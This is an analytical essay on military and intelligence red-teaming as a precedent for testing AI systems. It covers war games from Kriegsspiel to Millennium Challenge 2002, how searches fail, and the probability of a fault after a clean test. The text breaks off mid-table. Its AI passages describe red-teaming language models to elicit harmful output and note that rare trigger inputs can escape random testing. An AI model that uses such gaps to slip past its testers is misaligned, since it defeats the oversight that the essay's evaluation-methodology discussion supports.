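# Military and intelligence red-teaming as a precedent for testing AI systems

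## What red-teaming is and what a search that finds nothing can show

Red-teaming is the practice of appointing people to attack, or argue against, their own side's plan, system or judgment, in order to find weaknesses before an enemy or an accident exposes them. Armed forces have done this in some form since the early nineteenth century. Intelligence services and computer-security specialists took it up later, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use the same method under the same name. The older practice has left a long record, part of it public, of warnings that proved right, exercises that organisers scripted and surprises that no exercise had covered. That record bears on a question every AI developer faces when a red team finds nothing, which is how much less likely a serious fault is now than before the search.

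### One name, four practices

The red team acts or thinks as the adversary. The blue team is the side whose plan, system or defences are under test. War games and exercises also have a control group (or white cell), which runs the event, sets its rules and decides outcomes. It is unrelated to the control group of a medical trial. Adjudication is the control group's ruling on what a move achieved, such as whether red's missiles sink a blue carrier. Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers* describes a modern arrangement in which officers make their moves in separate rooms while a "control cell" feeds the moves into a computer and tells the teams the results. *Forging Wargamers* warns against relying on the computer's verdict alone, because nobody learns from a pass or a fail if they can't follow the events that led to it.

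A tester's scope is the set of permitted targets, methods, times and tools. In military and security work, the rules of engagement define it. Uptake is whether the organisation believes a finding and acts on it.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), written by a task force of advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, defines red teams broadly. The definition covers any group that an enterprise sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes or assumptions, whether the group plays the enemy, argues as devil's advocate or offers independent judgment. This breadth is convenient for managers but makes results harder to interpret, because finding no problems means something different in each kind of work.

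In a war game, people play the opposing sides and make decisions in turn. The game produces a chain of decisions and rulings, and its value depends on how well the players understand the enemy and how honestly the control group adjudicates. Alternative analysis is desk work in which analysts develop explanations that compete with an intelligence service's main judgment. Sometimes one of them serves as devil's advocate and argues against the prevailing view whether or not he believes the argument. The Defense Science Board gives the example of a 1998 commission on the ballistic missile threat to the United States, led by Donald Rumsfeld, which examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions. No umpire can settle a dispute like that, though events may do so years later.

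Covert and penetration tests are carried out on real systems. In a covert test, authorised testers try without warning to defeat a working security system. In a penetration test, they try to break into a network or a building, with or without notice. The internal watchdog of the US Department of Defense (DoD), its Office of Inspector General, describes military cyber red teams that use previously unknown software flaws, among other tactics, to get through several layers of defence. The National Security Agency (NSA) had accredited ten such teams by September 2019. Covert and penetration tests need little adjudication, because it is clear whether the testers got in.

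In AI red-teaming, people or programs look for faults in an AI system by trying to make it behave harmfully. The target is a real system, as in a penetration test, but somebody must rule on the result, as in a war game, because whether an answer counts as harmful is a matter of judgment. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, say that companies rarely discuss how they make that judgment, and that what counts as red-teaming "remains fuzzy".

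### How the method reached AI

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game developed by Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son, which they say the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. Prussian officers used such games to try out new tactics during the wars of the 1860s and 1870s, and by 1884 war-gaming had spread to the American forces, especially the Navy, according to the Hoover Institution. Gillespie and colleagues say instead that the US military coined the term and that red meant the Soviet Union. The two accounts are compatible, since an old convention of marking the enemy in red on maps would have suited the Cold War.

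In the 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran simulations for the US government, built the first political-military games. The results depended a good deal on who was playing. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back.

The NSA brought red-teaming into computing in the 1980s, when it appointed teams to play the attacker against classified systems. In the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for much the same job. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 authors from universities, companies and policy institutes, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) urged AI developers to make extensive use of red teaming, especially for critical systems, and presented this as a lesson from computer security. In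 an appendix, they asked whether there were ways to promote the uptake of lessons from older exercises, and what physical penetration tests could offer people who test AI in the physical world.

AI red-teaming then spread before these questions were answered. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the following summer more than 2,000 volunteers at the hacker conference DEF CON tried to make large language models produce harmful content. In October 2023 a US executive order required developers of the riskiest models to share the results of all their red-team safety tests with the government. The government has since rescinded the order.

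Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming lost something when AI companies adopted it. In their account, it began as a way to challenge assumptions before anything was built, whereas AI companies mostly test models that already exist. This makes the older practice look slightly better than it was. The Defense Science Board's chairman called the Pentagon's own record with red teams "mixed at best", and the task force complained that managers too often brought in a red team only after major problems had appeared.

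### Four points at which a search can fail

A serious fault can survive red-teaming because nobody thinks of the attack, the rules forbid it, the organisers overrule its result, or the organisation learns of the result and does not act. Different people usually control each step: the testers devise the attacks, whoever writes the rules sets the scope, the control group rules on the results, and management decides whether to act on them. An organisation can therefore improve one step a great deal and gain very little.

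People inside an exercise find it hard to notice an attack that none of them has thought of. A participant in US government games of the early 1960s told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, about sessions in which a red team and a blue team handled crises around Berlin. The designers expected the crises to escalate to the brink of nuclear war, and the control team fed both sides false information to provoke them. This rarely worked, and game after game ended with hardly any use of nuclear weapons.

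The participant was willing to conclude only that senior American officials of that period could not bring themselves to be reckless, even in a game, and that they attributed the same caution to the Soviets. He hoped it was also true that real escalation is difficult. A red team of cautious Americans is a poor way to find out what an incautious Soviet leader would do. The Defense Science Board calls this problem mirror-imaging and lists it among the typical failures of surrogate adversaries.

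Rules can exclude an attack for good reasons. In June and July 1945, the British flew a full-scale mock raid against the German air-defence command in Denmark, which they had captured intact, to learn how well their electronic countermeasures had worked. No German fighters took part, and most of the operators were inexperienced because nobody had attacked that part of the system during the war. The Defense Science Board counts the operation as a success, and the British did learn something about jamming, but they could learn much less about a defence with its fighters in the air. AI testing also has exclusions, some of which nobody wrote down as rules. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing still takes place in English.

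The usual example of an overruled result comes from Japan's Combined Fleet, which spent four days in May 1942 gaming its plans for Midway and beyond. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against his own side. The Defense Science Board also describes this case, and it found a related fault in Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American exercise in which organisers orchestrated events that should have been open to free play. An overruled finding is particularly misleading to later readers because in the final report it can look just like a test that blue passed.

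Failures of uptake are the easiest of the four to explain, and they appear to be common. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012) found that organisations assessed by the Pentagon's cyber red teams did not correct or mitigate all the vulnerabilities, partly because the red teams had not reported their findings effectively. A red team can therefore find a real vulnerability that goes unfixed without anyone deciding to ignore it.

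### Schelling's impossibility theorem

Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, argued in a 1987 essay on war games, which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things that* (2020) reprints, that however rigorous the analysis, a person cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He called this an impossibility theorem. An opponent gets around it to some extent, because the opponent's moves come from someone else's thinking. Schelling wrote that games also motivate people and let officials try out policies they would not yet want to propose in earnest, but these benefits don't show that a game can yield anything ordinary analysis could not.

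The participant who spoke to WGBH described a game in which Americans, British, French and Germans tested a new procedure for handling a crisis. The crisis would pass through three stages, with responses agreed in advance for each. After two and a half days, everybody accepted that the procedure had mainly shifted the argument from what to do next to which stage they were in. This seems obvious once pointed out, but apparently it took a game to reveal it.

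The theorem also limits the remedy, because ten people together still cannot list the things that would occur to none of them. Conversable Economist proposes formal structure as another aid, because an analyst using even a simple supply-and-demand model has to go through the possible reasons for a change in price. This helps, but a structure covers only the variables that somebody put into it.

Schelling had addressed the same problem earlier, in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of the Japanese attack of December 1941. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints much of the foreword. He argued that the American government expected trouble, but had thought so hard about a few obvious Japanese moves that it did not hedge against the one Japan made. He attributed this to a habit of confusing the unfamiliar with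 the improbable. A contingency that planners have not considered seriously looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and do not consider it seriously. This circular reasoning can continue indefinitely without any evidence about the contingency itself. If the same planners write a red team's scope, they carry their blind spot into its rules.

The foreword also lists other forms of surprise, several of which match the points of failure above. The list includes contingencies that occur to no one, contingencies that everyone assumes are somebody else's job, and the alarm that has gone off so often that someone has disconnected it. Schelling called the general condition a "poverty of expectations", and the 9/11 Commission later wrote of a failure of imagination.

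Planners have some reason to neglect unfamiliar contingencies. These are endless, most never happen, and nobody writes a history of the ones that planners were right to ignore. Wohlstetter herself warned that after an attack people forget the misleading signals and the true ones stand out. Schelling conceded that the planners who count are also busy with budgets and alliances, and he called that a genuine dilemma. His argument shows that a short list of familiar dangers is not evidence of safety, but it provides no way to decide which unfamiliar dangers deserve the money.

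### The arithmetic of a clean test

A little probability makes these limits exact. All the numbers below are illustrations; none is a measurement of any real red team.

Suppose a serious fault exists with probability *p*. If it exists, it lies within scope with probability *r*, and if it lies within scope the red team finds it there with probability *s*. A faulty system then fails the test with probability *rs* and passes with probability 1 − *rs*. Assume that the team raises no false alarms, so that a sound system always passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a system which passed is faulty all the same:

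*P*(fault | clean test) = *p*(1 − *rs*) / (1 − *prs*)

Suppose *p* = 0.3, *r* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.95, and there are 2,000 systems. Of these, 600 have the fault. It lies within scope in 300 of them, and the red team catches 285. That leaves 315 faulty systems among the 1,715 that pass, so a pass lowers the estimated chance of a fault from 30% to 18.4%. A perfect search within the same scope would lower it only to 17.6%, because 300 of the 315 missed faults are out of scope.

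| Chance the fault is in scope (*r*) | Chance of finding it there (*s*) | Chance of a fault after a clean test, from *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 2% |

If everything is in scope and *s* is still 0.95, the figure drops to about 2%. Spending on wider scope would help an organisation in this position far more than spending on better testers, which would make almost no difference.

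The quantity *r* is also harder to estimate. An organisation can estimate *s* by planting faults and counting how many the team finds, although the result holds only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. This method doesn't work for *r*, because estimating *r* means judging how much of the danger lies outside the rules, including danger nobody has imagined. Two honest people can read the same clean report and arrive at 2% and 18%, and they can't tell from the report which of them is right.

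The calculation can also include the other two points of failure. If organisers overrule one valid finding in five, the chance that a fault within scope reaches the report falls from 0.95 to 0.76, and the chance of a fault after a clean report is 21% when *r* = 0.5. Uptake, the share of findings that are repaired, affects how many faulty systems go into service, but not how to read a clean test, since it concerns only tests that found something. With full scope and *s* = 0.95, an organisation that repaired everything its red team found would send out 1.5% of its systems with the fault. If it repaired 60% of the findings, the share would be about 13%.

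Hiring more teams helps only if they miss different faults. Suppose ten teams each miss half of all faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given fault is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. Now suppose that 30% of faults lie where none of the ten would look. Each team can still miss exactly half of all faults, as in the first case, by finding about 71% of those in the places where it does look. Together the ten will find nearly all the faults in those places but miss about 30% of the total.

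Comparing the teams' results does not expose the gap either. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one sample, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. If two of these teams each find 50 of a system's 100 faults, with about 36 in common, the same method gives an estimated total of 50 × 50 / 36, or roughly 70. The estimate misses the 30 faults in the teams' shared blind spot, so their search looks more thorough than it was.

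A team with different blind spots helps, which is why the split between RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists was informative. The American missile-defence programme deliberately set up such a team. For one long-running red team, it recruited about half a dozen young officers and civilians at a time, with recent engineering degrees, no special knowledge of missile defence and no classified information, and told them to devise countermeasures. They built several from commercial parts, and some worked well enough to demonstrate in flight tests. The Defense Science Board could not tell whether the programme had changed much as a result.

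In AI red-teaming, a program can run thousands of attacks overnight. If none succeeds, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate. If a system fails at a true rate *q*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *q* gives about 3/*n*. So 300 trials without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 lower the bound to about 0.1%.

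The bound applies only to the kinds of situations the testers sampled, and only if they sampled them in the proportions in which they occur. If 2% of real use is of a kind they never sampled, and the system always fails there, the overall failure rate can be as high as 2.1% after 3,000 clean trials. More trials of the same kind cannot show that the rate is below 2%. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately. If only one input in ten million triggers a flaw, 3,000 random trials will almost certainly miss it, but anyone who learns that input can trigger the flaw every time.

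## War games that gave accurate warnings before a war

Some exercises and war games have produced scenarios close to a later disaster, but the organisations that ran them changed little in response. Writers on war-gaming often cite four such cases, which are less alike than the retellings suggest.

### Pearl Harbor, February 1932

In February 1932 the US Army and Navy fought a mock campaign over Oahu, the Hawaiian island where Pearl Harbor is located. In the scenario, an enemy called Black held the island and an American force called Blue had come to retake it, so Blue acted as the red team. Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell commanded Blue's two carriers, *Saratoga* and *Lexington*. The U.S. Navy's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932) is his account of the exercise. Early on Sunday 7 February, in squalls and a rough sea, he launched about 150 aircraft from forty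 miles offshore. They attacked the island's airfields, including the one in the middle of Pearl Harbor, and an army post inland. The planes met little opposition, and all of them returned.

The umpires were harder on Yarnell than the defenders had been. They ruled that a submarine had torpedoed *Saratoga* while she was recovering her planes, and Yarnell's table for the next morning lists 26 aircraft lost to enemy action. By the evening of 10 February, after two more raids, the umpires had cut his air force to 52 planes and put *Saratoga*'s flight deck out of use. American Heritage's *Early Warning*, a popular account, quotes their conclusion that carriers could hardly attack Oahu "in the face of strong defensive aviation" without great losses. Yarnell objected that umpires decide in haste, with incomplete information and under rules that "often react in artificial, misleading, or unforeseen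 ways". He believed that in a real war his raids would have given Blue control of the air.

Yarnell's report does not fully support the account in *Early Warning*, which presents him as a prophet outvoted by the battleship admirals. He thought it "hardly likely that this or any other nation will ever have sufficient carriers" to risk them against shore defences when there was another way, and he expected a real enemy to fly from captured outlying islands. Shane Reilly, writing in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, finds that senior admirals did learn from the exercise, concluding that they would need more carriers and aircraft.

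The services treated the exercise mainly as training. The Joint Board's *Grand Joint Exercise Number 4*, the official plan, gives the general object as teaching the Army and Navy to work together. Reilly shows that the Army learned a good deal about landings. Getting the guns, wagons and draught animals ashore took more than seven and a half hours, which made a strong case for proper landing craft.

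On 7 December 1941, also a Sunday, six Japanese carriers approached from the north unseen and attacked Pearl Harbor. The attack resembled Yarnell's in the 1932 exercise, but there were important differences. Yarnell wanted to wear down Black's air force before a landing, and he lists no ships in harbour among his targets that morning. The Japanese aimed to destroy the fleet and did not land troops. The 1932 garrison also knew that it was at war in the exercise. Time's *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4*, a report from the month of the exercise, describes defenders who expected an attack on Pearl Harbor and patrolled the coast. They had moved their main ammunition reserve and parked dummy planes on the harbour airfield, and several of Yarnell's squadrons attacked the dummies. Yarnell also said that safety rules had made him launch much closer to the island than he would have in wartime. The exercise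 was good evidence that carriers could reach Oahu unseen, but rather poor evidence of what bombs and torpedoes would do to anchored battleships on a peacetime morning.

### Midway, May 1942

The Japanese war games before Midway seem to have given a warning that was suppressed. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) retells how the officer playing the Americans sent bombers from Midway Island against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled two dice to decide the number of hits and got nine, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Ugaki thought this ludicrous and cut the hits to three, so *Kaga* sank but *Akagi* was only damaged. *Kaga* then returned to play for the next phase, much as organisers refloated American ships in an exercise sixty years later.

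On 4 June, bombers from American carriers destroyed both of those Japanese carriers and two others. Aircraft based on Midway had attacked several times that morning without hitting a carrier, so Ugaki was right to doubt the number of hits the dice had given them, and even three was too many. His mistake was to treat the loss of carriers as a scoring error, when he could have asked how the plan would work without them.

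In another version, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, an overview by the US Navy's official history office, the player did exactly what Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander, would later do, and the umpire ruled his moves "impossible". If this version is correct, the game gave a far better warning than the dice did, because it anticipated the American ambush itself. The two versions also disagree about the umpire, who acts honestly in the other version but dismisses an accurate warning in this one.

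The dice story comes from a post-war book by two Japanese officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, and Fuchida is a doubtful witness. Wargame Space's *Divebombers, Mr. Rico! Zillions of 'em!* (2014) recounts that readers accepted his claim that the Japanese carriers were minutes from launching their own strike when the American dive-bombers arrived, and that two historians, Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, later checked it against evidence other than survivors' memories and rejected it. Fuchida may still be right about the dice, and the book says Okumiya was the umpire who threw them. But both men were writing after a defeat, when a story about an arrogant staff was convenient. Parshall and Tully do accept the general picture, calling the games "four days of scripted silliness", and the museum also thinks the staff regarded them as a formality.

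Steeljaw Scribe's naval history blog *Countdown to Midway* describes a last round of Japanese war gaming that ended on 25 May and exposed a gap in the air search for American ships. The carrier *Akagi* sailed two days later. When the battle began, the Japanese commander did not know that the American carriers were waiting north-east of Midway.

### SIGMA, 1964

In 1964 officials in Washington were debating whether bombing North Vietnam would make its government give up the war in the South. The Pentagon's war-gaming office tested the idea in a series of games called SIGMA. According to the archive's description of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, the first game of that year ran from 6 to 9 April, with three teams of about fifteen people drawn from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. It used free adjudication, in which the control group decides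 outcomes using its judgment rather than dice or tables. A second game followed in late summer.

The whole series ran from 1962 to 1967, and War on the Rocks describes its results as remarkably consistent. Across the different scenarios, bombing alone did not win the war, the ground war did not stay limited, and the Americans could not control the escalation. The players included McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force.

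The late-summer game was part of a larger study by several departments, which was meant to test whether Hanoi would surrender to save its factories. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985), a Los Angeles Times article, reports Robert Johnson's account of the study, which he directed. Johnson's committee doubted from the start that Hanoi would surrender, and the game supported that view. The committee's doubts were correct, but they make the game weaker as independent evidence, because under free adjudication the organisers' expectations can easily influence the rulings.

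The administration went ahead, beginning sustained bombing and landing US Marines at Da Nang in March 1965. Saigon fell ten years later. It is less clear why the games had so little effect. H. R. McMaster's history *Dereliction of Duty* recounts that William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior State Department official, found their conclusion too harsh. The Hoover Institution sees little evidence that the games influenced policy and asks whether officials overlooked, dismissed or concealed the lessons. Ignorance is the least likely explanation at the top, because the papers filed with the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* include McGeorge Bundy's invitation to play and his acceptance. Concealment from everyone else is more plausible, since the study was kept secret during an election campaign in which the president was promising not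 to send Americans to fight an Asian war.

The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting the dates of the bombing campaign and the Da Nang landing. These predictions are probably less impressive than they sound, because the players included people who would soon help make those decisions, and a game that reproduces its players' intentions has hardly predicted anything. The forecast of Hanoi's response is the one that deserves credit, because none of the players controlled what Hanoi would do.

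### Desert Crossing, 1999

Desert Crossing was more a seminar than a game, because nobody played an enemy who could make countermoves. On 28–30 June 1999 CENTCOM, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, presented a draft plan for Iraq after Saddam Hussein to more than 70 participants from the Pentagon, the State Department, the National Security Council and the CIA. They discussed a "worst case" and a "most likely" scenario. The National Security Archive, a research institute that obtained the papers, describes the event as in effect a feasibility study for part of the main war plan for Iraq.

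A 1999 war game on Iraq assumed a force of 400,000 troops and still ended in disorder. Participants warned that removing Saddam Hussein would not by itself bring stability, and that the United States knew too little about the people who might replace him. The invasion came in March 2003 with a much smaller force, and an insurgency and a civil war followed. About 144,000 American troops were in Iraq when CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems* reported on documents from the game in 2006.

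Two generals disagree about what happened to the findings. Anthony Zinni, who commanded CENTCOM in 1999, recalled telephoning his old headquarters after he retired, before the invasion, to recommend that the staff revisit Desert Crossing. *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006) quotes him as saying they replied that they had never heard of it. Victor Renuart, who was CENTCOM's director of operations, said planners considered the conclusions but rejected them because they called for three armoured divisions and the planners wanted one, with some light infantry. Both men may be right about different people in a large headquarters, though each had his reputation at stake.

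The archive's director, Thomas Blanton, told CBS that, judging by the game, even 400,000 troops would have left a failed state. The war confirmed that a small force would find the occupation very hard, but it could not test Blanton's claim because nobody sent 400,000 troops. The after-action report, which Strother also quotes, records general agreement that the United States would act only with coalition partners, except in an extreme emergency such as a humanitarian catastrophe or the use of weapons of mass destruction. Britain and a few other countries joined in 2003, so perhaps this was not entirely wrong, but it was a poor guide to how readily the United States would go to war.

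### Why people set the warnings aside

People in these cases discounted results on four different grounds. Three of the four cases involve a complaint that the result was unrealistic, made by the umpires of 1932, by Ugaki and by William Bundy. This complaint is sometimes correct, as with the bombers from Midway, and a control group needs to be able to correct silly results. It helps to look at which results get corrected, because an umpire who questions lucky rolls on both sides is trying to improve the game, while Ugaki's corrections favoured his own side.

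The second ground is that the plan was already fixed. This explains much of the Midway case and, if Renuart is right, the Iraq case too. Staff who run a game two days before the fleet sails can use it to rehearse, but they can do little with a warning. The third ground, from Zinni's account, is that the report never reached the planners. Secrecy makes this more likely, and CENTCOM did not declassify the Desert Crossing report until 2004. The fourth ground, that the event was only training, best fits the 1932 exercise, where it fairly described the organisers' aim.

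Each of these problems needs a different remedy. Better circulation of reports would have helped if Zinni is right, but not if Renuart is. Keeping the senior officer out of the adjudication would have preserved the dice result in the Midway game, but the operation might still have gone ahead on schedule.

Pearl Harbor fits none of the four. An account on the US Navy's history blog says that carriers made mock attacks on the base in at least four major fleet exercises between the wars and achieved surprise every time, and that the two admirals who commanded the fleet there in 1940 and 1941 knew how vulnerable it was. The U.S. Army and Navy's *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action* (1941), a paper of 31 March by the air commanders on Oahu, said that a sudden raid on ships and naval installations might cripple American operations in the western Pacific "for a long period". The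 men responsible therefore had the warning in writing eight months before the attack, and they believed it. But because they had no date, acting on it meant searching in every direction day after day, and they did not have enough long-range planes to do that.

### Nimitz's remark and the games that missed

The best-known testimony for war games comes from a lecture Nimitz gave in 1960 at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. He said that so many people had played out a war with Japan in the college's game rooms, in so many ways, that nothing in the war was a surprise except the kamikazes, the suicide pilots of its last year. The Hoover Institution treats the remark as part of a myth about the college. Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame History* (2019) reproduces a more careful version, in which "at one time or another, someone or other at the college" had experienced everything except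 the kamikazes.

Prewar games did not warn the US Navy about the range of the Japanese Type 93 torpedo. It ran on compressed oxygen, which American experts thought too dangerous to use, and it went much further than they expected. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* counts seven US cruisers and nine destroyers among the Type 93's victims, most of them hit while their crews believed they were out of range. A game probably could not have revealed this, because players take the range of the enemy's torpedoes from the rules, and whoever wrote the rules had the same wrong figure as everyone else. StrategyPage's *Book Review*, on a history of the Navy's interwar exercises at sea, also finds gaps in convoy work and anti-submarine warfare, both of which the Navy needed badly in the Atlantic in 1942.

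The careful version, that someone or other had met the event in a game, would probably be true even if the games had no predictive power. *America Adapting*, a paper published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, counts 136 strategic and operational games at the college between the wars, 127 of them against Japan. If an event of the war had only a 3% chance of turning up in any one of those 127 games, and the games were independent, the chance that it turned up at least once would be 1 − 0.97^127, or about 98%. Players would also have met a great many events that never happened, and they could not have told from the games which events would happen.

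Sunday Magazine's *Army and Navy Go to 'War' for Hawaii* describes a 1925 exercise in which the attackers landed on Oahu undetected and marched well into the interior. The 1932 exercise also ended with landings. Judged by its result on the day, the 1925 landing was as alarming as Yarnell's raid. A planner who took it equally seriously would have spent his money on defending the beaches, where no enemy has ever landed.

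Selection bias can make war-game warnings look far more accurate than they were. To use invented numbers, suppose that war games produce 200 warnings of disaster, of which 20 come true. Writers later retell 15 of the 20 that came true and 2 of the 180 that did not. A reader who knows only these 17 warnings would find that 15 of them, or 88%, were right, although the true rate was 10%.

Hindsight also changes how these war games are retold. *Early Warning* describes Yarnell's planes hitting ships in the anchorage and the Army's headquarters at Fort Shafter on that first Sunday morning. By Yarnell's own account, they bombed the fort three days later, and he mentions no attack on ships in harbour. Both changes make the 1932 exercise look more like the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. Most retellings of Desert Crossing likewise leave out the consensus about coalition support.

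Even so, the claim that warnings were available holds up. The documents for the 1932 exercise, SIGMA and Desert Crossing date from before the events, so those warnings cannot have been invented afterwards, and the organisations involved cannot claim that the danger was unimaginable. The evidence for Midway is weaker. No number of remembered successes can show how often such warnings are right. Repeated results within one series of games are stronger evidence. Separate fleet exercises included at least four surprise attacks on Pearl Harbor, and bombing failed in the same way in game after game. Chance in a single game cannot explain either pattern, though games that share the same assumptions can also share the same mistake.

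The games may have been valuable even if most of them forecast badly. *Winning a Future War* (Friedman 2018) argues that gaming at Newport made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to turning a battleship navy into a carrier navy. That argument rests on what officers learned over twenty years. A fair test of the forecasts would use a complete series, such as the 136 college games, and record what each game led its players to expect before comparing those expectations with the war.

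## The Millennium Challenge 2002 exercise and its rules

In the summer of 2002, a red team sank much of the American fleet a few days into the largest joint experiment the US military had yet run. The organisers put the ships back into play, increasingly restricted the red team, and brought the exercise to an American victory. Senior officers then presented the result as support for a new way of fighting.

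Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who commanded the red team, set out his objections in a 21-page memo dated 12 August, three days before the exercise ended. In 2024 the Pentagon released part of it as *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Department of Defense, 2002). According to the National Security Archive (2024), one of its researchers had requested the memo in 2013, and five agencies reviewed it over the next eleven years. The command that ran the exercise also wrote a 752-page final report, in which it agreed with Van Riper on the main point.

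### A hypothesis about a war in 2007

Millennium Challenge 2002 ran from 24 July to 15 August. Congress ordered the exercise, and US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the services to fight together, organised it. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), an article by one of the command's analysts, puts the cost at $250 million and the number of personnel at 13,500. Live troops trained at nine sites, while staff at 17 others worked with 42 linked computer models. The scenario was set in 2007.

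*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), an account based on interviews with most of the senior officers involved, describes the two sides. Blue had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell and represented an American joint force. Red had 90 people under Van Riper and played the forces of a rogue general who held the south of a Middle Eastern country, four disputed islands and a stock of chemical weapons.

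The command wanted to know whether American forces could carry out "rapid decisive operations", campaigns that would settle in weeks what had previously taken months. Three ideas were supposed to make this possible. The standing joint force headquarters was a permanent staff of about 55 specialists who could form the core of a wartime headquarters at short notice. Operational net assessment was a shared body of intelligence that treated the enemy as a system and predicted how it would respond to pressure at different points. Effects-based operations used diplomacy, economic pressure and information as well as force, to change the enemy's behaviour more than to destroy its army. According to Myers, the exercise tested the hypothesis that a headquarters with all three could conduct rapid decisive operations "against a determined 2007 enemy", so a fair test needed an enemy who was trying to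 win.

The command's analysis plan, which Van Riper quotes, defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept. The definition did not include rejecting it. General Buck Kernan, who led the command, was more open-minded in public. DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, a military news report on his July briefing, says he expected some of the things under test to fail, though not most. GAO's *Military Transformation* (2002), a review of the wider programme that summer by Congress's audit office, found that the Pentagon had no meaningful measures of what its joint experiments were contributing.

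Van Riper had reason to be wary after playing the enemy in Unified Vision 2001, an earlier event in the same programme. At a crucial point the control group told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles. Zenko recounts that Blue's commander had never known where they were, and that the organisers had assumed future American sensors would find them. The concepts depended on this assumed capability, but the command later told Congress that the event had corroborated effects-based operations. When Van Riper complained, the command promised him an honest exercise with free play the following year. Kernan said on the eve of Millennium Challenge that Red had "the ability to win here".

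### Red's opening strike

Blue began with an ultimatum containing eight demands and a deadline of 27 July. Its ships were already in the Gulf, and Red had twice tried to open talks without success. Outside the exercise, the United States had recently announced a policy of preemptive strikes. Van Riper decided that the general he was playing had to attack.

Red fired missiles from ground launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats loaded with explosives attacked the fleet. Zenko puts the losses at 19 ships, including the carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Van Riper recalled that the attack lasted ten minutes at most.

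Retellings tend to focus on the speedboats, and the release of the memo led to press coverage about the dangers of low-tech warfare. But Van Riper listed small boats among the assets that "had minimal effects", and a reporter at a Pentagon briefing in September quoted him as blaming cruise missiles for most of the naval losses. Even if some of the speedboats' feats were physically impossible, leaving the boats out would not change the result much.

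The strike surprised Blue, but its staff could have anticipated it. Red had rehearsed the strike over land on 26 July with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue did not react. An intelligence assessment dated 15 July had already described Red as training to hit a valuable American target with air- and surface-launched missiles at nearly the same moment.

Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, acknowledged this failure at the September briefing. According to the transcript, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he said that operational net assessment was supposed to let the staff see and know everything, and that "obviously, it failed". Cash could see both sides and knew that the attack was coming. Bell suspected it from his experience and his conversations with other commanders, but his staff had no idea.

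The number of ships lost is much weaker evidence than the missed warning. Kernan gave two reasons to distrust the number. Commercial traffic confined the live ships to narrow lanes near the shore. The organisers matched the simulated fleet's position to theirs, which put it within sight of the enemy, although the Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the ships' automatic defences in the model because they kept firing at civilian airliners and merchant ships.

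The linked models had a third fault, discovered afterwards, that prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. Van Riper reports this fault too, although it had helped his side. His expert on ship damage, a retired naval officer with thirty years in surface warfare, removed every hit by an air-launched missile and found that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer, the cruiser *Antietam*. Nobody appears to have rerun the attack with the fleet over the horizon and its defences working, which might have changed the result much more.

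### How the organisers restricted Red

Van Riper ended most items in his memo by judging how much the restriction would affect an assessment of the concepts. The table lists the main restrictions and the point at which each interfered with the search for weaknesses.

| What the organisers did | Effect on the assessment, according to Van Riper | Point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Moved Blue's fleet into the Gulf unopposed before play began | Moderate | Scope |
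| Barred Red from starting major attacks at night | Significant | Scope |
| Limited Red's ballistic missiles to set launch times | Significant | Scope |
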